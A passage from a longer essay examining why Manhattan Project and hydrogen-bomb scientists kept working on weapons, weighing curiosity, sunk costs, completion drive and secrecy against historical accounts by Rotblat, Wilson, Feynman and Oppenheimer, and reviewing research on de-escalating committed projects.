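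### What the committee stopped arguing about

Oppenheimer told the board that the committee never again raised the moral and political issues after Truman's decision (p. 269 of the same volume). Truman announced that decision on 31 January 1950, more than a year before Teller and Ulam's idea, so the committee cannot have dropped its moral argument because the design was technically sweet. The members heard the news that afternoon at a meeting that David Lilienthal, then chairman of the Commission, compared to a funeral party. Some asked whether they should resign, and Lilienthal urged them not to.

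The committee kept raising technical objections. In September 1950, it expressed "misgivings" about the value of the intensive work on the hydrogen bomb. A special panel under Oppenheimer then concluded that the weapon was unlikely within five years and that Los Alamos should concentrate on atomic bombs. Lewis Strauss, who had championed the hydrogen bomb while on the Commission, complained in a draft memorandum in February 1951 that people who had once given moral reasons against the weapon were now giving scientific ones.

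Strauss suspected sabotage. The members may have just kept to the questions that an advisory committee could still ask after the President had decided. Either way, their remaining case against the bomb depended on it being impractical. The new design ended that case within weeks, and by October 1951 the committee was calling it a "possibly encouraging line of attack" that could lead to a test within a year. Because the committee had already given up every other argument, a sweet design left it with almost nothing to argue about.

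Oppenheimer kept arguing about the hydrogen bomb after he welcomed the new design at Princeton. In 1952, he chaired a State Department panel on disarmament that considered postponing the first full test to leave time for an agreement with the Soviet Union. The design was still technically sweet and had not yet had its full test, so by his own account the argument should have come later. The test went ahead on 1 November.

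## How fascination with a problem keeps researchers working

Oppenheimer told the board that scientists build a sweet thing first and argue about its use afterwards, but he didn't explain why the argument should wait. Research on curiosity suggests that an open question attracts people's attention and that progress makes them want the answer more. Absorbed in the work, they may then think less about other things and put off asking whether they should be doing it until they have the answer. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps and thin for the last.

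### Clicking pens to find out

Loewenstein's *The psychology of curiosity* (1994) describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in what they know or understand. He meant the theory to explain why curiosity is intense, impulsive and short-lived, and why it often ends in disappointment.

People will make sacrifices to learn an answer even when it is of no use to them. In the lottery experiments of *Curiosity or savouring?*, participants gave up time to see the outcomes of the more uncertain lotteries, and they were curious about uncertain losses as well as uncertain wins.

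Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested whether people would seek an answer they expected to be unpleasant. They showed 54 students ten pens and said they could click them while they waited. For half the students, red stickers marked the five pens that would give an electric shock and green stickers marked the five that wouldn't. The rest saw only yellow stickers and knew that some pens would shock them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students with yellow stickers clicked about five pens on average, while those who knew what each pen would do clicked about three, two of them red.

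A student who wants to feel one shock and one harmless click needs only two labelled pens, but an average of 2.7 unlabelled pens if half of them are live. This explains only about a third of the gap, and Hsee and Ruan removed the problem in a second experiment by giving every student ten pens of each colour. According to Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, students clicked 42 per cent of the yellow pens and 14 per cent of the others.

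In the first experiment, the students who clicked yellow pens got only slightly more shocks, about two and a half each if half of those pens were live, compared with two for the students who could have avoided every shock. A third experiment used 48 buttons that played either running water or nails on a chalkboard. Students clicked about 39 buttons when most of the labels were question marks and about 28 when most of the labels were clear. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

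*Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults* (Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2023) reports four follow-up experiments with 407 people. In the first, 35 Japanese students decided 100 times whether to uncover a picture of an animal. Sometimes they knew which animal it was, and sometimes they knew only that it was, for example, like a mosquito but not a mosquito. When the animals were unpleasant, the students uncovered 47 per cent of the uncertain pictures and 32 per cent of the certain ones. Uncertainty made little difference when the animals were neutral (89 against 87 per cent), possibly because the students were already looking at nearly everything.

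Scientists may be no more drawn to uncertain, unpleasant outcomes than anyone else, although Hsee and Ruan call their results particularly relevant to scientists, "a community with high curiosity". In Yagi and colleagues' first experiment, students who scored higher on curiosity questionnaires were not significantly more likely to uncover the uncertain unpleasant pictures, but 35 people are too few to rule out a modest link. Yagi and colleagues also found that older adults scored lower on the questionnaires than younger ones but responded to uncertainty in much the same way.

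In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee asks whether people might develop weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy their curiosity. One reason to doubt that his experiments with electric-shock pens support this is that the students took the shocks themselves. People who will accept a shock to learn something may be much less willing to let somebody else take it, and the experiments never gave them that choice.

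### Whether progress sharpens the wish to know

The next step, that progress makes people more curious, is harder to support. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* reports that people were more curious about a lottery when its outcome was more uncertain. Progress on a problem usually reduces uncertainty, so this finding suggests that curiosity might fall as people get closer to the answer.

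A calculation makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose the open question is whether a device will work, and the chance that it will is p. A standard measure of uncertainty, entropy, is

> uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, measured in bits, is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when the odds are even. For a long shot with a 5 per cent chance, it is 0.29. If early results raise the chance to 50 per cent, it rises to 1, and when success is 90 per cent likely, it falls to 0.47. If curiosity followed this measure, curiosity about a long shot would rise with early progress and then fall with later progress, just when the completion effect should be growing.

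The hydrogen bomb doesn't fit this measure well. In 1949, Oppenheimer's committee gave it odds of success that implied nearly maximum uncertainty, but Oppenheimer found the problem technically sweet only in 1951, when success had become likely.

Loewenstein's theory suggests a better explanation, because an information gap makes people curious only if they notice it. *The demand for and avoidance of information* describes these gaps as "specific unanswered questions that capture attention". Progress can turn general ignorance into specific questions. Teller and Ulam's design did this by giving physicists a definite mechanism with many particular things to calculate. An outsider who had not followed the calculations would not have seen what was missing and would have had little to be curious about.

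This is an inference from the theory. The experiments with pens, lotteries and pictures gave people their answers almost at once, so they can't show what happens to curiosity over months of partial success. Loewenstein's point that curiosity is transient also counts against the idea that a single question could hold a laboratory's interest for years. A long project would need a supply of new questions, which research usually provides.

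In the lottery experiments, people became more curious but less happy as the outcome became more uncertain. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis for later work, that curiosity may be an unpleasant state that people want to end. If so, a scientist could be unable to leave a "technically sweet" problem alone even without enjoying it much.

### Putting off the moral question

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for complete absorption in a task. He thought people were most likely to reach it when a task stretched their skills, had clear goals and gave quick feedback. None of these conditions concerns whether the task is worth doing, so a weapons calculation can meet them all, just as a chess problem can.

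Flow can't by itself explain why physicists leave a moral question unasked for two years. People in flow lose track of time and of matters outside the task, which may include moral questions, but the state lasts only for hours. Physicists also go home and lie awake at night, when they could consider those questions.

Hsee and Ruan's experiment with insects comes closer to showing that people put off thinking about consequences. Online participants could uncover pictures of centipedes, cockroaches and silverfish. As in the other experiments, they uncovered more when they didn't know what they would see. When they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they uncovered fewer and were happier overall. If they had already been weighing the consequences, having to make a prediction should have made little difference. However, they were predicting their own disgust, which is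 very different from judging harm to other people.

People may also avoid a question they have noticed. *The demand for and avoidance of information* argues that people seek information about questions they like thinking about and avoid information about questions they don't. A physicist who enjoys the calculations and dreads discussing their use would then have two reasons to keep calculating.

Researchers may neglect a moral question because they are absorbed in a technical problem or because they are avoiding the question, and the remedy depends on which. A colleague who raises the question at a meeting may be enough for people who are absorbed, but people who are avoiding it will probably put off the discussion. Neither kind of neglect is inevitable. Oppenheimer's committee argued about the morality of the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when nobody knew how to build one.

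Postponing the ethical question can also be sensible. If only one idea in ten works and a group settles the ethics of each one in advance, nine of its ten debates will be about ideas that fail. Ulam's view that it was better to find out whether a horrible possibility was real partly reflects this reasoning.

But waiting only makes sense if the group can still act on its conclusion afterwards. In the original worked example, a critic who agreed to wait until the group had spent 80 would need to show almost four times as much harm to win the argument as one who objected at the start. By then, the group would also know how to build the device, and someone else might have the power to decide whether to use it.

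### Scientists and inventors

In the interviews reported in *The hypothesis becomes forced*, curiosity came up as a key motive both for scientists doing exploratory work and for those who said they tested hypotheses in the textbook way. One said he loved to think in a "curiosity-driven rather than application driven" way. The interviews were about how scientists choose and carry out ordinary research.

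The evidence used here on dangerous research is mostly participants' accounts, such as Oppenheimer's testimony and Joseph Rotblat's later list of reasons his colleagues stayed at Los Alamos. The experiments on curiosity did not follow scientists deciding whether to continue hazardous work. A study of such scientists would have to ask how badly they wanted the answer, before and after they got it, and then track who left.

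The closest thing to a field study is a survey of independent inventors, whose work is rarely dangerous. Thomas Åstebro and his colleagues surveyed inventors whom experts had advised to stop. The survey covered 780 inventors, all Canadian, according to The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*. Their paper, *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, reports that 29 per cent kept spending money on their projects after the advice and 51 per cent kept spending time.

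The advice rested on a detailed assessment. Åstebro and Koehler's *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* describes an assistance programme for inventors in which an expert rates each idea on 37 attributes and combines the ratings by judgement into a forecast. They compared such forecasts with what happened to 559 ideas.

After being advised to stop, optimistic inventors spent 166 per cent more than pessimistic ones. Inventors who had already spent $10,000 spent another $10,000. This may be a sunk-cost effect, but inventors with more money or costlier kinds of invention would probably have spent more at both stages anyway. Overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference. Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, also found that inventors who had spent longer on an invention were more likely to discount the advice.

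Some of these inventors may have been making a reasonable bet. *The Return to Independent Invention* follows 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Of these, 60 per cent lost money, but six returned more than 1,400 per cent, and the average return across all 1,091 was 11.4 per cent. An inventor with about a 3 per cent chance of avoiding a loss might still go ahead in the hope of a very large return. However, the sample also included inventors whom experts had not told to stop, and those who were told to stop presumably had worse prospects. The inventors were also mostly risking their own money, whereas a hazardous project puts other people at risk.

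The survey covered optimism, overconfidence and past spending, but not how interesting the inventors found their problems. The best hint of fascination is that many more of them kept putting in time than kept putting in money. This could be because they enjoyed the work or because they had run out of money.

### Telling fascination from the other forces

Either fascination or sunk costs may lead a scientist to refuse to stop, so an observer can't tell the cause from the refusal alone. But the two explanations predict different behaviour in other circumstances.

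| Force | When the pull should be strongest | Who should feel it most | If somebody else publishes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascination | While the question is open | People who understand the problem well enough to see what is missing | It fades |
| Sunk-cost effect | After the most spending | Anyone who knows about the spending, however dull they find the problem | It remains |
| Completion effect | Just before the end | People working towards the goal | It remains if the goal was a finished device |
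| Self-justification | After bad results | Those who made the first decision | It remains |

The last column helps interpret Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question. A rival had already built such a plane, yet most people still wanted to finish the company's own, so curiosity about whether it could be done is a poor explanation for their answers.

Reactions to a proof that the device can't work should also help distinguish curiosity from escalation of commitment. The proof answers the question, so it should satisfy a curious scientist nearly as well as success would. It is very bad news for someone defending an old decision or hoping to recover past spending. Teller wept over the unfavorable calculations in 1950, which suggests that curiosity was not his only motive.

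A little evidence suggests that curiosity fades when people know what they will get. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people sitting alone with their thoughts could give themselves electric shocks. A smaller proportion did so in the study where they had been able to try each strength beforehand, and the paper suggests exploration as a possible motive. But participants showed no clear preference for the shock of unpredictable strength, which curiosity should have made the most attractive, and most tried all four kinds.

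In a real project, the rows of the table overlap. After a successful test, a fascinated team may carry on because it has new questions, such as whether the device could be smaller. *Choice Boosts Curiosity* (Romero Verdugo, van Lieshout and colleagues, 2022) also reported that people become more curious about things they have chosen themselves, and a replication published in 2023 got consistent results. A founder who is keener than a newcomer may therefore be justifying the original choice, or may find the problem more interesting because they chose it. The two would be easier to tell apart after bad news, since self-justification should make the founder keener, while there is no particular reason for curiosity to do so.

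The sunk-cost row may also mix several motives. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* points out that researchers have rarely tested whether the questionnaire scenarios all measure the same thing.

### Curiosity about dangers

Curiosity can also work against a hazardous project. Ulam and Fermi's calculations, for example, cast doubt on the early hydrogen bomb design. A team that only wants to succeed has less reason to do such work. *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior* warns that curious people take more risks, but it also cites studies that link curiosity to creativity and better job performance, both useful to someone looking for faults in a design.

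The experiments on unpleasant pictures also look encouraging for safety research. Uncertainty made people more willing to look at something unpleasant, as safety researchers must, so an unexplained hazard may hold their attention better than a familiar one on a checklist. The difficulty is getting others to listen. If scientists resemble Adomdza's inventors, they will discount a warning more the longer they have worked on the project, so the same finding would have more effect in the first year than in the fifth.

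Another possibility is to give the team a different problem. But Loewenstein ties curiosity to a particular gap in knowledge, which a new puzzle would leave open. In the later experiments by Yagi and colleagues, people chose to look at unpleasant information to reduce their uncertainty even when they could have seen something neutral or pleasant. A pleasant alternative was evidently not enough to draw them away, so a substitute problem would probably have to be at least as puzzling as the work it replaced.

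People who leave a project may also keep wondering about it. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) describes research suggesting that people have a strong urge to learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even though the answer can bring regret.

A team may find a substitute project easier to accept if it uses what they have already made. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* describes a 1996 experiment by Arkes in which people imagined owning a company that had spent $40,000 on a tent project. The project was 90 per cent complete when a competitor brought out a better and cheaper product. They could finish it or sell it for $5,000. When the buyer wanted the project only for scrap, 88 per cent chose to finish, but when the buyer was a roofer who could use it, 66 per cent did. The spending, progress and price were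 the same, so the difference came from what would happen to the work. A weapons laboratory that moved to a civilian problem using the same instruments and methods would also keep its staff's earlier work in use, and would give them new questions to answer.

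## Los Alamos after the German bomb threat had gone

Many of the scientists at Los Alamos had joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe knew that Germany had no bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The first American test was still almost ten weeks away, and work at Los Alamos went on as fast as before.

### From a German threat to a Japanese target

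Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised early in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and tried to put the idea out of his mind. After Germany overran Poland that September, he proposed the research to James Chadwick, who headed his laboratory in Liverpool. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), his only justification was that the Allies needed a bomb so that Hitler would not use his. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, after the rest of the British team had left Liverpool without him.

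| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, says at a dinner that its purpose is to subdue the Soviets |
| September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill agree that they might use the bomb against Japan |
| October 1944 | Chadwick tells Rotblat that Germany is not working on a bomb |
| Late 1944 | The Alsos mission, an American team searching Europe for the German project, finds that it had got nowhere |
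| 8 December 1944 | Rotblat leaves Los Alamos, and on 24 December he sails for Britain |
| January to April 1945 | Robert Wilson holds a meeting on the bomb's consequences |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| June 1945 | Scientists in Chicago object to using the bomb on civilians, and a panel that includes Oppenheimer supports using it |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test, succeeds |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

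The people behind the project never all shared one purpose. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, retells a conversation from the memoirs of Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission. Early in 1945, Goudsmit remarked to an officer representing Groves that the Americans wouldn't have to use their bomb now. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it. The end of the German threat removed the reason to continue for a physicist who only wanted to deter Hitler, but not for an official who wanted a weapon.

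The evidence for Groves's remark is Rotblat's memory of a dinner at the Chadwicks' house, and he reported it in different ways. In 1985, he wrote that Groves had called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, but said he wasn't sure of the exact words. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he quoted Groves as saying "one purpose". Lamperti quotes another interview, in which Rotblat gave the phrase as "the whole purpose" and said he still remembered the words. The wording matters because a general could easily have thought the bomb would be useful against the Soviet Union while building it mainly for use in the current war.

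The October date is also uncertain. The historian Martin Sherwin, who conducted the 1989 interview, questioned it because the Alsos mission only got its evidence later in the year. Philip Morrison, another physicist on the project, had also told Sherwin that he kept looking for signs of German work until quite late. Rotblat said he was sure. Chadwick often heard intelligence before others did, so Rotblat may well have known before most of his colleagues that his reason for working on the bomb had gone. Lamperti writes that officials didn't share the Alsos findings with Los Alamos, although the scientists there came to understand the conclusion.

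So for most of them, the reason for building the bomb was certainly gone only once Germany surrendered. That leaves a shorter period to explain than people sometimes suppose, since the test came 69 days after the surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima 90 days after it.

### Rotblat's account of why others stayed

When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file containing the accusation that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of the file was invented. The chief let him go but forbade him to tell anybody why he was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

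Rotblat first publicly described leaving the project in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He told Sherwin that he hadn't wanted to talk about it and wrote the essay only because an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him to. In the extract *Rotblat Account*, he asks why colleagues who had also joined because of the German bomb threat did not leave when he did.

Curiosity was the reason scientists gave most often for staying. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others were willing to wait until the war with Japan was over because they believed the bomb would save many American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would damage their careers.

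Rotblat describes all these people as scientists with a social conscience, and says they were a minority. The majority "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He gives curiosity as the most common reason among the minority who had thought about the question, and does not say that it kept most of the laboratory working.

Rotblat gathered his colleagues' reasons for staying from conversations before he announced that he was leaving and from others "much later". He gives no names or numbers. He didn't see how his colleagues reacted to Germany's surrender, because he had left five months earlier, and Lamperti says that he had to promise not to contact them. Most of what he knew about the months after the surrender must therefore have come from people looking back after Hiroshima, when they had a reason to justify having stayed. He wrote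 his account up to forty years after these conversations.

His emphasis also changed. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) attributes the undiminished pace largely to inertia, saying the scientists had gone so far that they were eager to see how their efforts ended. That sounds more like a wish to finish than curiosity about physics, although somebody could feel both. He still mentions the war with Japan, but not careers. The article is about the later peace movement and covers the matter in a few sentences, so the difference may only reflect that.

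Rotblat's account of why he left also needs care, because the official story about his reasons was partly true. At the start of the 1985 essay, he says he has left out personal matters that were not unimportant. He had always meant to return to Poland and had heard nothing from his wife, Tola. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he learned in March 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her.

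He had also doubted the project for most of his stay. Soon after arriving, he saw how much effort a bomb required and concluded that Germany, already losing the war, could hardly build one. He kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. Waiting like this can be reasonable, since he had a definite question and left soon after he got the answer.

When Sherwin asked why he had acted differently from his colleagues, Rotblat said he felt a special responsibility because he had started the work in Liverpool himself. Theories of self-justification would predict the opposite, that the person who starts a project finds it hardest to abandon. But Rotblat had spent months in 1939 working out a single reason that would justify a bomb, and he could tell when that reason no longer applied. Colleagues who joined because a respected physicist had recruited them may never have had to state their reasons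 so exactly. Lizka, in an essay about him for the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that he was also less attached to life at Los Alamos than many others.

### What Wilson, Feynman and Oppenheimer remembered

Robert Wilson led the experimental physics division and had been a pacifist before the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the laboratory's name for the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that security officers would make trouble, but Wilson held the meeting anyway, in the building that housed the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. About twenty people came and discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer also came, and dominated the discussion.

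In the end they agreed to continue, but for a new reason. Delegates from many countries were due to meet in San Francisco on 25 April to found the United Nations, and Oppenheimer argued that they should not plan the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. Wilson and his friends also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it first. They thought this secrecy would be dangerous, because if they could build a bomb, anybody could.

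This reason concerned the future, not past spending, but it depended on a date. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, nearly three weeks before the first test, which the army then kept secret. As Wilson remembered it, this reason had therefore also lapsed before anybody knew whether the bomb would work. Someone could still have argued that the world needed to know about the bomb before the new organisation started work in 1946, but Wilson does not describe anybody raising the question again after the date had passed.

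His recollections are also hard to reconcile. Lamperti quotes him writing in *The Conscience of a Physicist* (1970) that Germany's defeat had not made him reconsider his part in the work, and that as far as he knew none of his friends had raised the question either. Twelve years later, he remembered about twenty people arguing over almost exactly that question. Perhaps the meeting had settled the matter for them, so nobody raised it again in May. Or perhaps they had discussed whether the laboratory should continue, but not whether they themselves should stay.

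*Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (Word and Silence, 2019), a collection of participants' words taken mostly from biographies and histories, quotes Wilson from a documentary about Oppenheimer. He said he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was beaten, but leaving "simply was not in the air". He compared himself and his colleagues to automatons carrying out a programme.

Richard Feynman, then a young theorist, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that he came to Los Alamos with Wilson's group after the authorities stopped its project at Princeton. In the BBC interview *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, broadcast in 1981, he said that he had joined because the Germans were a danger and had then worked to make the project succeed. He said he had been wrong, and immoral, "not to remember the reason that I said I was doing it". When Germany lost, it didn't occur to him to reconsider.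 In a passage on the quotation website Quotewise, he adds that such work is a pleasure and that "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop".

If Feynman's account is right, he never weighed whether to carry on, whereas Staw's students weighed bad news and carried on regardless. The weight he gave to past effort therefore can't explain his decision. His failing was much simpler, and advice about sunk costs wouldn't have corrected it.

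Oppenheimer gave his explanation much closer to the events, in a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. He said they had built the bomb partly out of fear that the enemy would get it first, though that fear had worn off a little as victory became certain. He also mentioned curiosity and a sense of adventure. But he said the real reason was that the work had been "an organic necessity", because a scientist believes that it is good to find out how the world works. He was not defending himself before a board this time, but he was reassuring people who had begun to feel guilty. That gave him a reason to say that they could not have stopped, rather than that they had forgotten to ask whether they should.

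Wilson remembered that "nobody slowed up a bit" after Germany's surrender. At his 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer said he didn't think the laboratory had ever worked harder to speed up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb. People may have been rushing to finish because the end was near. But Oppenheimer also told the board that they were under great pressure to have the test done before Truman met Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which opened the day after Trinity. A deadline from Washington would have sped up even people who had no wish to see the project finished.

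### Refusals and objections

Some physicists refused to help make the atomic bomb, though Oppenheimer said in 1954 that he did not think anybody had opposed making it. A reader's comment under Lizka's essay mentions two of them, Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti. Meitner, who had given the first physical explanation of nuclear fission with her nephew Otto Frisch, turned down an invitation to join the British team in 1943. Rasetti had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome and was living in Quebec when he declined to join the related project in Canada. He later gave up most of his physics work to study geology and fossils.

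Oppenheimer wanted Isidor Rabi as associate director, but Rabi declined, partly because he was working on radar and thought the war could be lost without enough of it. Lamperti reports that Rabi's wife did not want to move, and that Rabi had strongly opposed bombing since seeing pictures of a Japanese attack on a suburb of Shanghai. He still visited Los Alamos as a consultant and later accepted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

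These people show that it was possible to resist the problem's attraction, at least for those who had not yet started and so had nothing half-built to give up. Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience during the war. His colleagues believed he had gone home for family reasons, and anyone else who left with a similar cover story could be missing from the record.

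Other scientists stayed and argued about how the bomb should be used. The most vocal were in Chicago, where physicists had designed the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. James Franck, a German émigré physicist, chaired a committee there that included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Seaborg told the Academy of Achievement that the question of using the bomb on Japan arose once Germany had surrendered and the bomb looked certain to work. In June, the committee sent a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asking the government not to use the bomb on civilians and calling for international control of nuclear energy.

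Wilson travelled between the two laboratories about once a month to pass on technical information, and also carried news of these discussions. He favoured a demonstration but did not know that the Chicago scientists had formally proposed one to the government.

The government's own scientific advisers on the matter, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, reported in June that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any special competence in political, social and military problems. Szilard then organised a petition to the President. About 70 Chicago scientists signed the final version, dated the day after Trinity, but it did not reach Truman before the bombing.

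Before Trinity, people at Los Alamos mostly voiced their objections in conversation. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr talked about the arms race he expected after the war, and Rotblat said these talks awakened his sense of responsibility. Wilson remembered sitting on the floor among awestruck listeners while Bohr agonised. In a later essay that Lizka quotes, Wilson admitted that much of the talk was playful. He wrote that he only really understood what they had been making when he saw the explosion, after which "almost all of us changed gears almost immediately".

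The change was not as immediate for everyone. At the parties after the test, Feynman sat on a jeep and played the drums, while Wilson sat moping and told him that they had made a terrible thing. On the day of Hiroshima, Otto Frisch felt sick when he saw friends hurrying to book tables for a celebration in Santa Fe. By October, according to a remark collected by Word and Silence, Oppenheimer thought that his scientists were thinking only about the bomb's social and economic effects. Many of them joined new associations, which merged into the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control.

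Those who had waited for the test before joining the debate had almost no time to take part. The army issued the order to use the bomb on 25 July, nine days after Trinity. By then the advisory panel had reported, and the objections in Franck's report had gone unheeded. Los Alamos followed Oppenheimer's sequence of building first and arguing later quite closely, but the argument came too late to affect the first use of the weapon.

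### Weighing the explanations

The war with Japan may be enough to explain the government's decision to finish the bomb. In May 1945, the United States was planning to invade Japan that November, and it had already paid most of the bomb's cost. Officials who thought the bomb would shorten the war would have finished it even if another country had given it to them unfinished, so past spending did not distort their reasoning. They could still have been wrong. Stimson later wrote that his chief purpose was to win with as few deaths as possible among the men he had helped to raise for the army, and a comparison that counts mainly those lives leaves out most of the people the bomb would hurt.

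The war is a less convincing explanation of why many of the scientists kept working. Wilson said he had thought he was fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". Saving American lives would have been an easy and respectable reason for Wilson or Feynman to give later. Instead they said they had not thought about stopping. That answer does them no credit, so I see little reason for them to have made it up.

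Officials worried about the cost. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and that a failure would bring relentless investigation. He suggested a review by scientists from outside the project. Stimson thought the memorandum silly, according to his diary, and responded by giving Roosevelt a list of the eminent scientists already working on the bomb. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him in May that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. Dwight Eisenhower recalled making Stimson furious that July by opposing the use of the bomb, and attributed the anger to Stimson's responsibility for the "huge expenditure".

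These are signs of pressure to show a result, which is not quite the same as the sunk-cost effect. An official who fears a congressional investigation is thinking about future consequences, mostly for himself. Byrnes also responded to the spending by asking whether the project should be checked, as an adviser worried about escalation would recommend, but he wanted to check whether the bomb would work, not whether the country still needed it. Eisenhower was guessing at another man's motives many years later. The scientists' recollections do not mention the money as a reason to continue, so any effect it had was probably in Washington.

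Curiosity and the wish to finish are harder to separate, because Trinity satisfied both. Curiosity should fade once the question has an answer, and Wilson's account of people changing gears after the test fits that. But within a month the scientists had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, and the war had ended, so the change can't be attributed to the test alone. Curiosity about whether the bomb would work also applies mainly to the plutonium design tested at Trinity. The scientists were confident enough in the simpler uranium design that the army dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test, but that bomb still had to be finished.

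Feynman's phrase about working for success and Rotblat's 2001 account both suggest a wish to finish, as does the contrast with Chicago. The Chicago laboratory had completed most of its part of the work by 1945, and its scientists had time to write reports about the consequences, while Los Alamos was at its busiest. People absorbed in a task would be expected to behave as those at Los Alamos did whether they were curious or just wanted to be done. But the two groups also differed in other ways, including that Chicago had Szilard, who would probably have organised petitions anywhere.

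Self-justification has the least support as an explanation for why the work continued. The project was succeeding, so nobody had to justify an earlier decision that had gone badly. The two men who worried most had also each brought others into the work, which should have given them more reason to defend it. Rotblat had started the Liverpool research. Wilson had brought his Princeton group to Los Alamos, and Feynman reminded him "You got us into it" when he moped.

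Some people may have stayed because they thought it wasn't their place to decide. Wilson recalled in *Co-operation or Chaos?*, an article from the first months after the war, that he could once have said that nuclear physics had "no immediate social function". Someone who believed that would have had little practice in asking what the work was for. Obedience to orders explains less, since Rotblat asked to leave and was in Britain within weeks of getting permission, and Wilson mentions no penalty for ignoring Oppenheimer's warning.

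Secrecy probably did more, because it kept scientists from learning what their colleagues knew and thought. Officials held back the Alsos findings, and fear of trouble with security officers discouraged open discussion. Wilson wrote in 1970 that he would have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists to leave after Germany's defeat, and that he regretted not leaving himself. He still did not know that Rotblat, who had run experiments on the cyclotron that Wilson's group looked after, had left before the defeat.

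## What has stopped hazardous projects

After Germany surrendered, no rule required anybody at Los Alamos to ask again whether the United States needed an atomic bomb. Most of the remedies for escalation that psychologists have tested either make the people in charge ask such a question or give it to somebody else. Psychologists mainly tested these remedies on investments that were losing money, so it also helps to look at dangerous programmes that ended. Two examples are the American biological weapons programme, which President Nixon stopped in 1969, and the effort to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules, which some of its own researchers turned against in 2024.

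MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* counts both closing a project down and making a major change of direction as de-escalation. Both programmes ended partly through a change of direction.

### Targets and budgets

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to reduce people's commitment to a losing course of action. The most effective included setting a minimum result in advance and changing course if the project missed it, making a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible, and judging people on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. According to Meyer, setting a minimum result reduced escalation most.

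A minimum target prevents people from lowering their standards as results get worse. When they set it, they have no failure to justify yet. But they need to know in advance what a bad result would look like. In a more complex simulation of a product launch, managers gained little from stopping rules they had set themselves, and they interpreted the incoming figures as better than they were. A rule from a well-informed outsider worked better.

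A performance target won't stop a project whose device passes its tests. A stopping rule for a hazardous project would have to concern its purpose or its danger, for example that work ends if the enemy turns out to have no bomb. Rotblat had in effect set himself that rule.

Making failure less threatening also weakens the need for self-justification and removes some of the career risk that can lead managers to hide a wrong guess. But people may start risky projects more casually if failure has no consequences for them. Staw and Jerry Ross suggested a compromise, described by Meyer, in which managers keep their jobs after a failure but may have to stick to smaller projects for a while. A test of Ross and Staw's advice in a working organisation found no support for reducing the risk of failure, but conditional support for having someone other than the person who started a project decide its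 future.

Judging people on their reasoning rather than their results has the least reliable evidence. Simonson and Staw found that accountability for results tended to increase escalation, which would be expected if managers persist to protect their records, while accountability for the decision process reduced it. Other researchers later repeated the experiment with materials as close to the original as they could make them, and then again with more participants and a stronger treatment. Neither kind of accountability had any effect in either experiment.

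All these remedies assume that people go on too long, but participants in Heath's research sometimes quit too soon, once a project's total cost had exceeded its value. *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (Heath, 1995) argues that people set a mental budget for a project and track their spending against it. An experiment with real money supported this account.

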